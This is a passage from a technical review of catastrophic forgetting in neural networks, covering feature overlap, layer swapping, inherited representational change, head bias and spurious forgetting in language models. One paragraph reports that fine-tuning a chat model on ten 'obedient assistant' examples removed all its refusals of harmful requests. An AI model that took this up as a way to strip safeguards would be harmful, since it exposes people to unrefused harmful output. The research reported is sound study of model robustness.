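Ramasesh and colleagues turned the view into a small mathematical model that predicts when a new task will harm an old one. It treats the network's output for a photograph x as a weighted sum of its features:

f(x) = θ₁g₁(x) + θ₂g₂(x) + … + θₚgₚ(x)

On the old task, everything trains as usual. On the new task, the features g stay frozen and only the weights θ learn.

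Take one training step on a new photograph x′ with loss L. Raising a weight θᵤ raises the output f(x′) in proportion to the feature gᵤ(x′), so the gradient for that weight is the loss gradient ∂L/∂f(x′) times gᵤ(x′). With learning rate η, the weight changes by

Δθᵤ = −η · ∂L/∂f(x′) · gᵤ(x′)

The output for an old photograph x uses the same weights, so it changes by the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the old photograph's feature:

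Δf(x) = −η · Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

where Θ(x, x′) = g₁(x)g₁(x′) + … + gₚ(x)gₚ(x′) is the feature overlap of the two photographs. For a batch of new photographs, one adds up the right-hand side over all of them.

Suppose the new photograph has features (0.6, 0.8) and the old one has (1, 0), so their overlap is 0.6. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the loss gradient −0.5, so the loss falls as the new photograph's score rises. The training step adds 0.03 to the first weight and 0.04 to the second. This raises the new photograph's score by 0.05. It also raises the old photograph's score by −0.1 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.03, although that photograph was not used in this step. If the old photograph's features were (−0.8, 0.6), the overlap would be 0 and its score would not change.

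So in this model, the new task can affect how the network classifies an old photograph only through the features they share. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to tell planes from cars and then cats from horses. They froze its features and rotated those of the cats and horses away from those of the planes and cars. The network forgot less as the overlap shrank. When the features were at right angles, the last layer's weights still changed a great deal, but the network did not forget the old task. A large change in late weights therefore does not cause forgetting by itself.

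In the version of the model with a separate head for each task, the new head trains first and then stays fixed while the layer below it learns. The change in the old task's output is then also proportional to the dot product of the two heads, so two tasks can share features without interfering if their heads are orthogonal.

### Why tasks of middling similarity suffer most

In the model, a network is guaranteed to forget little if two tasks have little feature overlap. More overlap doesn't always mean more forgetting, though. In their 2020 preprint, Ramasesh and colleagues give the example of a new task identical to the old one. The overlap could hardly be higher, but more training on the same photographs does no harm. Very different tasks and very similar ones should therefore both cause fairly little forgetting, with the most in between. Here, similar tasks must share correct answers as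 well as features. If the new task used the old photographs with the labels swapped, the overlap would be just as high, but the network would unlearn the old answers.

This helped explain why, in their results, learning a similar task caused less forgetting in one case and more in another. A network that had learned to tell ships from trucks forgot less of that task when it next learned planes and cars than when it next learned cats and horses. But a network that had first learned four classes, two animals and two vehicles, forgot the vehicles more than the animals when it then trained on planes and cars.

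Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what the first task required the network to distinguish. A network that has only sorted ships from trucks has not had to learn to represent animals differently from vehicles. Its features for any new task therefore overlap heavily with those for the old one, and the slightly less similar task causes more forgetting. A network that has sorted animals from vehicles has learned to represent them differently, so training it on vehicles mostly doesn't affect what it learned about animals. They supported this explanation by giving a network a third class of "other" photographs while it learned planes and cars. Its features for the planes and cars then overlapped less with those for the deer and dogs that came next, and it forgot less.

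The corresponding ImageNet results are more mixed, with the first half of the puzzle clear and the second half close to the noise. A network that learned ten kinds of animal lost 9 points of accuracy on them after training on ten other animals and 18 after training on artefacts, and networks that started with artefacts showed the same pattern. But when the network first learned both, training on more animals reduced accuracy by 17.5 points on the original animals and 15.3 on the artefacts, with an uncertainty of about 2 points on each figure. Training on more artefacts gave a similarly narrow gap in the expected direction.

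Ramasesh and colleagues smoothly varied the similarity between tasks by blending each new-task photograph and its label with an old-task photograph and its label. Forgetting was worst when the old task made up about 10% to 20% of the blend, an intermediate similarity but much closer to the dissimilar end. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) cites this group and two others that found forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

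Large pretrained networks, which forget less than networks trained from scratch, also fit the model. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) measured how much the features of CIFAR-10 classes from different tasks overlapped after a network had learned the old task but before it started the new one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.907 for a 101-layer ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pretrained one. Larger pretrained networks had less overlap and forgot less. Among networks trained from scratch, neither overlap nor forgetting clearly decreased with size.

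Pretrained ResNets forgot less than networks trained from scratch even when the researchers cut short the pretrained networks' old-task training to match accuracy, so their advantage did not come simply from doing better on the old task. But pretraining changes much more than overlap, and Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer offer lower overlap only as a partial explanation.

### What the model takes for granted

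The frozen-feature model explains how changes to the last layer harm an old task, but not why training changes the late layers more than the early ones, which it assumes. The assumption is also badly wrong for the networks that inspired the model. If the features stayed frozen, CKA would be 1 in every layer below the head, but in the CIFAR-10 ResNet it fell to 0.22.

The broader view has a similar gap. Training changes any weight whose change would lower the loss, even if that weight is already useful to both tasks. To explain why later layers change most, one would have to show that reusable features receive smaller updates, or that their updates alter activity less. Yosinski and colleagues' results show that early features can serve a new task, but they don't show either of these.

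In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied how far a network's features move during training, using a setting called γ₀. When γ₀ is close to 0, the network multiplies its output by a large number, so tiny changes inside it are enough to fit the labels and the features hardly move. This is the "lazy" regime. When γ₀ is 1, the features change substantially.

On CIFAR-10 split into a sequence of tasks, forgetting stayed low while γ₀ was small, then rose steeply at about the point where the features began to move. Across settings and network widths, networks whose features moved more also forgot more. Overall accuracy was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, which gave the networks a little freedom to learn new features. Widening a network reduced forgetting only while its features barely moved, which may explain why earlier studies of network size disagreed.

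Much of the forgetting in ordinary networks therefore seems to come with feature movement, which the frozen-feature model rules out. Task similarity also has a different effect in these networks. When Graldi and colleagues varied how many pixels of handwritten digits they shuffled between tasks, features moved less when tasks were more similar, at every setting and with no peak at intermediate similarity. But their measure averages movement over the network's blocks, so it does not show whether late features moved more than early ones.

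### Swapping late layers between tasks

A more direct test is to swap the late layers of a network after training on the old task with those of the same network after training on the new one. If late layers hold what is specific to a task, performance on the old task should drop when the new task's late layers replace the old ones.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, did this with a 19-layer VGG trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. They had found that in large networks, the early layers do nearly all the work of separating the classes, while the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compress the result. They cut the network where the tunnel began. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the experiment with an 18-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet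 classes, 50 per task, using both small and large versions of the photographs. The figures are accuracy on the old task, in per cent:

| Early layers from | Late layers from | VGG, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 32-pixel ImageNet | ResNet, 224-pixel ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task | Old task | 92.0 | 64.0 | 74.4 |
| Old task | New task | 92.5 | 37.6 | 54.3 |
| New task | Old task | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.6 |
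| New task | New task | 50.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

In the VGG, the new task's tunnel worked as well on the old task as the original tunnel did, so the late layers held nothing specific to either task. This was true only when the tasks had equal numbers of classes. A tunnel trained on fewer classes did badly on the task with more. In the ResNet, swapping the tunnels lowered accuracy by 26 points on the small photographs and 20 on the large ones. Harun and colleagues conclude that late layers do learn things specific to a task, and that the CIFAR-10 result doesn't generalise. The two studies used different networks and different photographs, so either could explain the different results.

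The third row is harder to reconcile with this view. Putting the old late layers back on top of the new early ones recovered nothing for the VGG and only 9 points and 1 point in the two ResNet cases. Keeping the old early layers and using the new late ones did much better in all three cases. Ramasesh and colleagues found the reverse when they reset stages from the top and from the bottom.

Some of the conflict probably comes from where the studies divided early layers from late ones. The ResNet's late part was only its last three or four layers, so its early part included some layers that Ramasesh and colleagues would have counted as late. For the VGG, the network's depth may matter more. Masarczyk and colleagues found that adding layers to a network lengthens the tunnel but leaves the part that separates the classes about the same size, roughly the first seven layers for a VGG on CIFAR-10.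 Ramasesh and colleagues' VGG had only ten convolutional layers, so its late stages would have included some layers that still build features for the task, whereas the late part of a 19-layer VGG consists almost entirely of layers that compress them.

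## The view that late layers change because of their position in the network

The late layers might change most because of their position in the network. If so, any network built as a chain of layers could show the pattern, whether or not its late layers hold anything specific to a task. Late layers might get larger updates because they are closer to the loss. Alternatively, all layers might get similar updates, but changes in earlier layers would also alter the outputs of later ones.

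### Larger updates near the loss

The error signal reaches an early layer through all the layers above it, and each of them multiplies it. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, write the combined multiplier for layer l of a plain network with L layers as

J_l = Φ′_L W_L · Φ′_{L−1} W_{L−1} · … · Φ′_{l+1} W_{l+1}

W_k holds the weights of layer k, and Φ′_k holds the slopes of its non-linear function at the current input. If every layer halves the signal, it has about a thousandth of its original strength ten layers below the output. This is the vanishing gradient problem. In *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, Singh, De and colleagues (2015) described gradients as extremely large near the output and extremely small near the input, and gave this as one reason deep networks took so long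 to train.

*LAARA* (2026) gives a formal version of this view. It limits the slope of the non-linear functions to β and the factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a vector to γ, so each layer multiplies the size of the error signal by at most βγ. The signal can't grow on its way back to the input if βγ is at most 1, but it may grow at every layer if βγ is larger.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) describes an extreme case in its study of why fine-tuning the language model BERT sometimes fails. In the failed runs, gradients vanished in most layers but stayed large in the top ones, so the top layers changed a lot while most of the network stopped changing.

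### Why the signal need not favour late layers

A shrinking error signal doesn't necessarily mean smaller updates, because a weight's gradient is the error signal multiplied by the activation that enters the layer. Suppose a chain has three weights, all 0.5, with an input of 1 and an error signal of 1 at the output. The error signal shrinks on its way back, so from the first weight to the third it is 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The activations shrink on their way forward, so the inputs to the same weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Each weight's gradient is therefore 0.25, and all three get the same update.

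Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, found the same thing in networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. With the usual random starting weights, the error signal shrank towards the input, but the gradients of the weights were about the same size in every layer. During training, these gradients became larger in the early layers than in the later ones.

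In the chain, any weight times its gradient equals the output times the error signal. With small steps, the squares of all the weights therefore change by the same amount, regardless of position. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) tested a version of this in a three-layer network trained by gradient descent from small random weights. After 10,000 steps, the squared sizes of the three weight matrices were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. Being near the loss gave the last layer no advantage in growth in this network, but the layers may not have moved equally far, because a matrix can change a lot without changing size.

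In modern language models, whether the late layers get larger gradients than the early ones depends on where the network applies layer normalisation, which rescales activity to a standard size. A transformer block adds its result to the activity that entered it. In the older design, Post-LN, the normalisation comes after this addition. In Pre-LN, which most large language models use, it applies only to the copy of the activity that the block computes on, so the error signal can travel back along the additions undiminished. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in this choice, and measured the gradients at the start of training. The Post-LN model had larger gradients in its late layers and almost none in its early ones, while the Pre-LN model's gradients shrank in the late layers.

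If gradient size explained the whole pattern, Pre-LN and Post-LN models should tend to change in opposite places. But Billa found that fine-tuning changed late representations most in both BERT, a Post-LN model, and GPT-2, a Pre-LN one. The comparison is imperfect because gradients in an untrained model may differ from those in a pretrained model during fine-tuning. *RoSA* (2026) measured gradients during fine-tuning in Mistral-7B, also a Pre-LN model, and in Qwen-2.5-3B. They spiked sharply in one early layer, were fairly flat up to about the eleventh layer, and were larger in the middle and upper layers. So late layers can receive larger gradients in practice, although the profile is far from the smooth rise that a shrinking product would give.

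Image models provide a clear counterexample. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) measured gradients in pretrained networks just before fine-tuning on three sets of photographs. In every model, the embedding layer, which comes first, had the largest gradient relative to the size of its weights. The difference was slight in ResNets and substantial in vision transformers. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that early layers often converge before late ones because their loss surface is smoother, contrary to the traditional belief about vanishing gradients.

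### From gradients to changes in activity

Late layers may not get larger updates even where their gradients are larger. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, but Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. A layer whose gradients are all a hundred times smaller than another layer's can therefore take steps of about the same length.

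The method of fine-tuning matters too. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix and trains a correction to it, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 16 needs 32,000 numbers instead of a million. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the updates from LoRA and full fine-tuning when a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on difficult reasoning problems. Under both methods, the layer that changed most moved about six times as far as the one that changed least. LoRA's updates were much smaller overall, especially in the early layers. They attribute this partly to conflicting gradients. In the early layers, words such as "wait" and "alternatively" pulled the weights in one direction and ordinary words pulled them in another, so the two partly cancelled. LoRA's early layers did not lag in this way on commonsense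 questions or on summarising long reports. Early layers can therefore change little for reasons other than their distance from the loss.

The larger problem for this version is that the late weights did not move further in the networks where the pattern first appeared, even though Ramasesh and colleagues trained them with gradient descent plus momentum, which normally takes larger steps when gradients are larger. But the harm doesn't depend only on how far the weights move, because a small update aligned with old-task activity can do more harm than a large one at right angles to it.

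### How later layers inherit change

The other version does not require updates to differ in size between layers. *Batch Normalization* (2015) used the term internal covariate shift for the change in a network's activations caused by its own changing parameters, and proposed normalising the activations to reduce it. The aim was to speed up training, but the same shift can also make representations change more in later layers.

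Take a chain of three weights, all 1.0, and an input of 1. The activations are 1, 1 and 1. Now suppose that training on a new task raises every weight by 0.1. The split into own change and inherited change gives the following:

| | After weight 1 | After weight 2 | After weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation after | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.331 |
| Total change | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.331 |
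| Own change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inherited change | 0 | 0.11 | 0.231 |

The updates are equal and the layers' own changes are equal, but the last activation changes more than three times as much as the first. Someone who looked only at the activations might conclude that the last layer had done most of the learning. (CKA would miss the change altogether, because a single multiplication can only rescale the activity. In a layer with many neurons, weight changes usually alter the pattern of activity as well as its scale.)

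Bernstein and colleagues prove a general version for networks with non-linear functions. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the network, the relative change in the output is at most

(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_L) − 1

where r_k is the size of layer k's update divided by the size of its weights. In the three-weight chain, this gives exactly 1.1³ − 1 = 0.331. With 16 layers and updates of only 1% each, it gives about 17%. When they changed all the layers of a trained network by the same relative amount, its loss rose roughly exponentially with the size of the change if the network had 16 layers, and much more gently if it had two.

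This is a ceiling, and real changes may fall well below it, because one layer's change can cancel another's.

### Why the step between two layers is not the later layer's own change

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, extends the split to whole blocks of a language model, non-linear functions included. Let K(l) be the activity that enters block l before training, and E(l) the amount by which that activity has changed afterwards. Let F(l) be the block's computation with its old parameters, and F′(l) its computation with the new ones. The change in the activity leaving the block is then exactly

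E(l+1) = S(l) + P(l)

with

S(l) = F′(l)[K(l)] − F(l)[K(l)]

P(l) = F′(l)[K(l) + E(l)] − F′(l)[K(l)]

S(l) is the change that block l creates, and P(l) is the change that comes from the blocks below it. If the input is unchanged, applying the equation block by block shows that the change at the end of the network is the sum of every block's own change, each transformed by all the blocks above it.

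Subtracting one layer's score from the next on a plot of representational change against depth doesn't give a layer's own change, because S(l) and P(l) have directions as well as sizes. Suppose a block inherits a change of size 4 and adds its own change of size 3. The total is 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Even if the inherited change came through the block at its original size, subtraction would give +3, +1 or −3, although the block's own change had size 3 in every case.

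A rise in activity change from one layer to the next also does not show that the later layer's weights changed. Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 1, and new-task training in an earlier layer moves them to 10 and 2. Relative to the old activity, the change is 1/√101, or about 10%. If a frozen layer then multiplies the first activation by 0.1 and leaves the second alone, its output moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), a change of 1/√2, or about 71%. The relative change is larger because the frozen layer shrinks the part of the activity that stayed the same.

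### A language model in which only a memory table learned

Wu's experiment provides a real example of inherited change. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 48 layers and is a mixture of experts, which means that each token (a word or piece of a word) activates only some of its parameters, in this case about 6 billion of 125 billion. It also has a separate memory table of 320 million rows. For each token, the model uses the latest pair and triple of tokens to look up 16 rows and feeds their contents into the activity at layer 2.

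Wu trained the model on seven tasks in a row. In each one, the model learned to inflect words in a different language, beginning with Northern Sami and Navajo and ending with Amharic. Each task had 5,000 examples, and Wu compared three ways of learning them:

- Memory table: only the rows that the current task's examples looked up could change, and every other parameter stayed frozen.
- Shared LoRA: a single rank-16 correction, spread across all the layers, kept training from one task to the next.
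- Merged LoRA: each task trained a fresh correction of the same kind, which Wu then added permanently to the weights.

The head stayed frozen in all three. After the seventh task, Wu ran 128 mathematics problems through the original model and each trained one, and compared the activations at the last token of the question. The measure is the size of the change divided by the size of the original activity, so 100% means that the difference is as large as the activity itself. On the mathematics problems, the results in per cent were:

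| Trained part | Layer 1 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 0 | 4 | 9 | 35 | 36 |
| Merged LoRA | 9 | 19 | 34 | 85 | 81 |
| Shared LoRA | 13 | 40 | 57 | 139 | 100 |

In the first row, all the new learning went into a table that the model reads at layer 2, and the parameters of layers 3 to 48 did not change. Everything in the row after layer 1 therefore comes from the change at layer 2, carried upwards. The row still shows the familiar pattern, in which the early layers hardly change and the last third changes a great deal. The same pattern appeared at a lower level on 64 programming problems, with 5% at layer 24 and 15% at layers 36 and 48.

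The frozen blocks magnified the change in places. On the mathematics problems, the activity entering the last layer's expert block had changed by 22%, and the block's output had changed by 75%. This weakens an inference from the CIFAR-10 experiments, where a sharp drop in similarity between two neighbouring measuring points suggested that the layers between them had themselves changed a good deal. In Wu's model, the change grew from 9% to 35% between layers 24 and 36, although no parameters there had changed.

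Both LoRA versions changed the weights of every layer, so their activity had already changed by 9% to 13% at layer 1. On the mathematics problems, the change peaked at layer 36 in both versions, and in the shared version it then fell from 139% to 100% by the last layer. These figures combine the change caused by a layer's own new weights with the change inherited from earlier layers. Wu could not separate the two because the recordings did not include runs of each layer's old weights on its new inputs, or of its new weights on its old inputs.

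The profile also depended on the inputs. Wu tested words from the languages the model had already learned, comparing the model just after each language with the model after all seven. With the memory table, the changes for these words reached 19% by layer 5 and 31% by layer 9, compared with only 4% at those depths for mathematics problems. The languages shared some of the table's rows, so later tasks overwrote entries that earlier ones used, while mathematics problems seldom used those entries. On the learned languages, the three methods had almost the same profile. The same change at layer 2 can therefore have a large effect within a few layers for some inputs and only in late layers for others.

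With the memory table, activity at the head on mathematics had changed by 25% after the first task, and the change stayed between 21% and 26% over the seven tasks. Successive updates pushed the activity back and forth, so they largely cancelled out. With shared LoRA, the change grew from 46% to 97%, and with merged LoRA it peaked at 76% after the fifth task, then fell to 64%.

Leaving the rest of the model alone did not prevent forgetting. The loss on the earlier languages rose by 0.305 with the memory table, 0.300 with shared LoRA and 0.157 with merged LoRA. Forgetting correlated with the change on each language's own words (rank correlation 0.85 across 18 language-method pairs) but not with the change on mathematics. The memory table also learned the hard languages less well. After training on Northern Sami, the model inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly with the memory table and 31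 or 32 with LoRA.

These results come from one training seed, one order of tasks and a few small sets of test inputs, and the layer profiles come from a single model. Wu repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B, with a new, empty table instead of a pretrained one, but measured change only at the input to the head. Again, the table changed mathematics activity least, with a change of 5% compared with 69% for shared LoRA. The methods used the same data but trained very different amounts of the model. A LoRA correction had 2.8 billion numbers, while the table rows for one task had between 8 and 24 million. This makes the differences in height between the profiles hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the finding that a late rise can appear in layers whose parameters never changed.

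### Inherited change can also fade

The peak at layer 36 suggests that later layers can undo some of the change passed on by earlier layers. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* by adding random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and tracking its effect through the later layers. When the noise was 0.01% as large as the activity, the relative change grew with depth wherever they added it. When the noise was 1% as large, the relative change still grew if they added the noise in early layers, but in middle or late layers it usually shrank, and the activity turned back towards its original direction.

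One explanation is that tiny changes pass through each layer almost as if it simply multiplied them, whereas larger changes are also affected by its non-linear parts. Normalisation, for example, can pull unusual activity back towards the patterns the model learned in training. Layers only a few places apart could differ a lot in how much noise they absorbed, so a layer's depth alone doesn't predict how much it absorbs.

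Two other studies had similar results. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance to a single token grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a chosen vector to a model's activity, and the activity returned over the following layers towards what it would have been without the vector.

So the three-weight chain is too simple to show how inherited change behaves in language models. But these experiments disturbed the activity once and didn't change any parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the network, so each layer adds a new change for later layers to absorb. Jing and colleagues similarly point out that when pruning removes weights from every layer, the total error can grow with depth even when the network partly absorbs each error.

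### What the view predicts if it is the whole story

If position explained everything, the content of the two tasks would have little effect on the pattern of change across layers. A new task similar to the first might produce smaller changes overall, because the network would start with a lower loss, but the changes should still grow towards the output. They should also grow towards the output when only an early part of the network learns, as they did on Wu's mathematics problems.

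The two versions predict different results when every layer gets an update of the same relative size. If larger updates near the loss cause the pattern, equal updates should remove it, but in the three-weight chain equal updates produce it. Billa's equal-step control tests which result occurs.

They also differ over what should happen when researchers restore old weights. If the late layers changed only because their inputs did, restoring their old weights would not recover accuracy on the old task, but restoring the early layers would. Ramasesh and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their CIFAR-10 networks, so inheritance cannot be the main cause of forgetting there. The swapping experiments of Harun and colleagues fit inheritance better. In their ResNet, putting the old last few layers on top of the new early ones recovered little old-task accuracy, so most of the harm came from changes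 in the activity those last layers received.

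## The view that the old task survives and only the output layer loses it

Rotating a layer's activity by half a turn destroys no information, but it is enough to make an unchanged output layer fail. Several research groups think much forgetting happens this way, with training on the new task rearranging the late layers' activity while the old task's output layer stays the same. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* makes a strong version of this claim, that in many standard cases representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". On this view, a large change in the late layers need not mean a large loss, though the view doesn't explain why those layers change most.

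### Two swapped features

Suppose the last layer before the head has two neurons, one responding to whiskers and the other to antlers. The old head uses the first neuron's activation as the score for "cat" and the second's as the score for "deer". A cat photograph produces activations of (3, 1) and a deer photograph (1, 3), so the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 88% in both cases.

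Suppose that training on a new task swaps the two neurons. The cat now produces (1, 3), and the head is 88% confident that it is a deer. The head gets every old photograph wrong, yet the layer still separates cats from deer as well as before. Swapping the head's two sets of weights would restore its accuracy.

Training on the new task doesn't discourage the swap. The new head learns alongside the neurons and can use either one to detect whiskers, so the new task's loss is the same in either order. The swap also needs no change in the earlier layers, and restoring the last layer's old weights would reverse it. The reset experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues therefore fit this account as well as they fit the idea that late layers hold what is specific to a task.

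A pure swap would leave CKA at 1, but in their CIFAR-10 ResNet it fell to 0.22 near the output. This view therefore needs a looser version, in which some linear map recovers the old activity from the new and can stretch and mix neurons as well as rotate them. In the earlier example with four photographs, stretching the second neuron tenfold would lower CKA to 0.71, but a new head could undo the stretch by dividing one weight by ten.

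Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tested the looser version on an 18-layer ResNet trained on image tasks in sequence. They used old-task photographs to fit a linear map from the network's new activations to its old ones. They then examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern. After the network learned a new task, many units that had been active on the old one became inactive, and applying the map reactivated a large fraction of them. In a sequence of ten tasks, that fraction shrank slightly as the network learned more tasks.

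### How a shared head favours the newest classes

The head can also lose a task through its own weights. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write a class's score as

score = ‖z‖ · ‖A‖ · cos(angle between z and A) + b

where z is the final activity, A holds the class's weights and b is its bias. A class can therefore win because its weights are large, even if the activity points more nearly towards another class. Let ‖z‖ be 1 and both biases 0. If an old class has weights of size 1 and a cosine of 0.9, it scores 0.9. A new class with weights of size 2 and a cosine of only 0.5 scores 1.0 and wins.

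When a single head learns classes one group at a time, training increases the weights and biases of the current classes and reduces those of past ones, because this is an easy way to lower the current loss. After five CIFAR-10 tasks of two classes each, Lesort and colleagues found a clear imbalance in favour of the last two classes. The pretrained features below the head were frozen, so any forgetting came from the head. In some settings, ordinary training gave much better accuracy when they changed only how the head computed its scores, or stopped it from updating the weights of absent classes.

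### Why a few stored photographs protect the features better than the head

In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) distinguish shallow forgetting, a fall in the network's own accuracy on old tasks, from deep forgetting, a fall in the accuracy of a linear probe on the last representation. They trained ResNets and vision transformers on ten tasks in sequence, starting some networks from random weights and others from pretrained ones. They also varied the size of the replay buffer, the share of each old task's photographs kept for later training. Small buffers prevented most deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting fell much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data.

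The gap was wide when all tasks shared a head and much narrower when each had its own. An old task's separate head doesn't compete with new classes, so it avoids the imbalance that Lesort and colleagues describe. Pretrained networks had almost no deep forgetting even with very little replay, so nearly all of their forgetting happened at the head.

For one variant, Lanzillotta and colleagues print the figures. They split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, kept 5% of the old photographs, and squeezed the ResNet's final activity into ten neurons before the head. Forgetting, in percentage points, was:

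| Head | Network's own output | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, new classes in each task | 52 | 26 |
| Shared, same labels in each task | 46 | 35 |
| Separate for each task | 18 | 15 |

The features were substantially damaged here. Even a new probe lost 26 to 35 points in the networks with a shared head, although the ten-neuron bottleneck may have made this worse.

Lanzillotta and colleagues start their explanation from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The activations for all photographs of a class shrink towards a single point, the points for different classes spread out evenly, and the output layer's weights line up with those points. They call the directions in which the current classes' points differ the active subspace. Once the output layer lines up with this subspace, gradients act only inside it.

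Lanzillotta and colleagues projected the average activity of each old class onto the active subspace. Without replay, the projection was almost zero shortly after the task changed, as it was for classes from later tasks. Whatever still distinguishes the old classes lies outside that subspace, where the new task's gradients don't change it. Only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step for learning rate η and decay λ. In their CIFAR-100 runs, η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so what remains would take about 69,000 steps to halve, or more than four tasks' worth of training. This would explain why a probe can identify the old classes long after the old head stops identifying them.

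Replay keeps a share π of each old class's activity inside the active subspace. The separation between two old classes, relative to their spread, then settles at a level proportional to (π/(1 − π))². This is above zero for any non-empty buffer, and Lanzillotta and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the classes stay separable. The guarantee is weak when π is small, since the expression is about 0.012 at π = 0.1. The evidence that small buffers are enough in practice comes from the experiments.

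The head needs more photographs because the few stored ones collapse too tightly. Suppose the stored cats all sit at (1, 0) and the stored deer at (−1, 0). A head that uses only the first number separates them, as does one that adds half the second number to the first. But if an unstored cat sits at (1, −3), the first head correctly scores it 1, while the second scores it −0.5 and classifies it as a deer. Training on the stored photographs does not favor the first head. These photographs also lie further out than the class as a whole, which shifts the boundary further from where it should be. To check this, the researchers built classifiers directly from each class's average and spread. When they calculated both from the stored photographs instead of the full data, the classifier did worse than the network's own head.

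Part of the gap has a simpler cause, though. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained the probe on all the old data, while the head had only the old data kept in the buffer, so with 5% replay the probe was trained on twenty times as many old photographs. Their theory also describes only the end of training, and they say that it leaves out the early steps, when forgetting probably begins.

### A language model that stops answering old questions

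Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) study those early steps in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes, so that they would know exactly what the model had learned and when. They first trained a language model from random weights on plain statements about 100,000 of these people. The old task was to answer questions about the same people, so it taught the model a format and no new facts. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in the earlier training.

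Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of the new task's 62,500 steps, and later rose to about 20%. At each stage, Zheng and colleagues took a copy of the model, trained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which concerned different facts. This recovered accuracy was still nearly 100% after 150 steps of the new task and 96% at the end. The retraining didn't include the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them from before.

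They found an even faster reversal in a chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in a standard test. Training it for ten passes on ten examples that cast it as an obedient assistant cut its refusal rate to zero. Ten passes on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate back to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task, which they call task alignment. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as old-task training had, which they interpret as undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in directions nearly perpendicular to those, especially in the bottom layers and the input embeddings, the table that turns each word into activity.

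In their simplified theory, a layer turns inputs X into WX, with one input per column, and training adds ΔW to the weights. If the update satisfies WᵀΔW = 0, then

(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

so the change in output is at right angles to every old output. For example, if the layer's old outputs all lie along the first axis, an update of this kind could move (2, 0) to (2, 1) but not to (3, 0). The old signal of 2 is still there. This explains survival better than failure, because a later layer that reads only the first number would notice no change. Old answers go wrong only if later layers also respond to the second number.

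In theory, freezing the bottom layers should help, because the shifts seem to start there and accumulate on the way up. With the bottom seven layers frozen and training stopped once new-task accuracy passed 99%, final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%. The other methods that used no stored data reached at most 23% at the same new-task accuracy. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%, so freezing recovered only part of the old-task knowledge still in the model.

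The effect of freezing varied widely in existing models. Freezing six layers cut the success rate of attacks on the chat model from nearly 100% to about 1%. On a sequence of knowledge edits, freezing one layer after the first task raised the edits' success rate from 62% to 71%, while freezing six from the start lowered it to 51%. Freezing seems to help most when the new task resembles what the model already does.

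Zheng and colleagues agree with Lanzillotta and colleagues that the old task survives, but they locate the loss of access near the input rather than in the head.

### A shift that hides every old fact at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) connect the two locations in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They also used invented people, split into two groups, A and B, whose answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. A model learned both groups together and then trained on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Accuracy on A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined.

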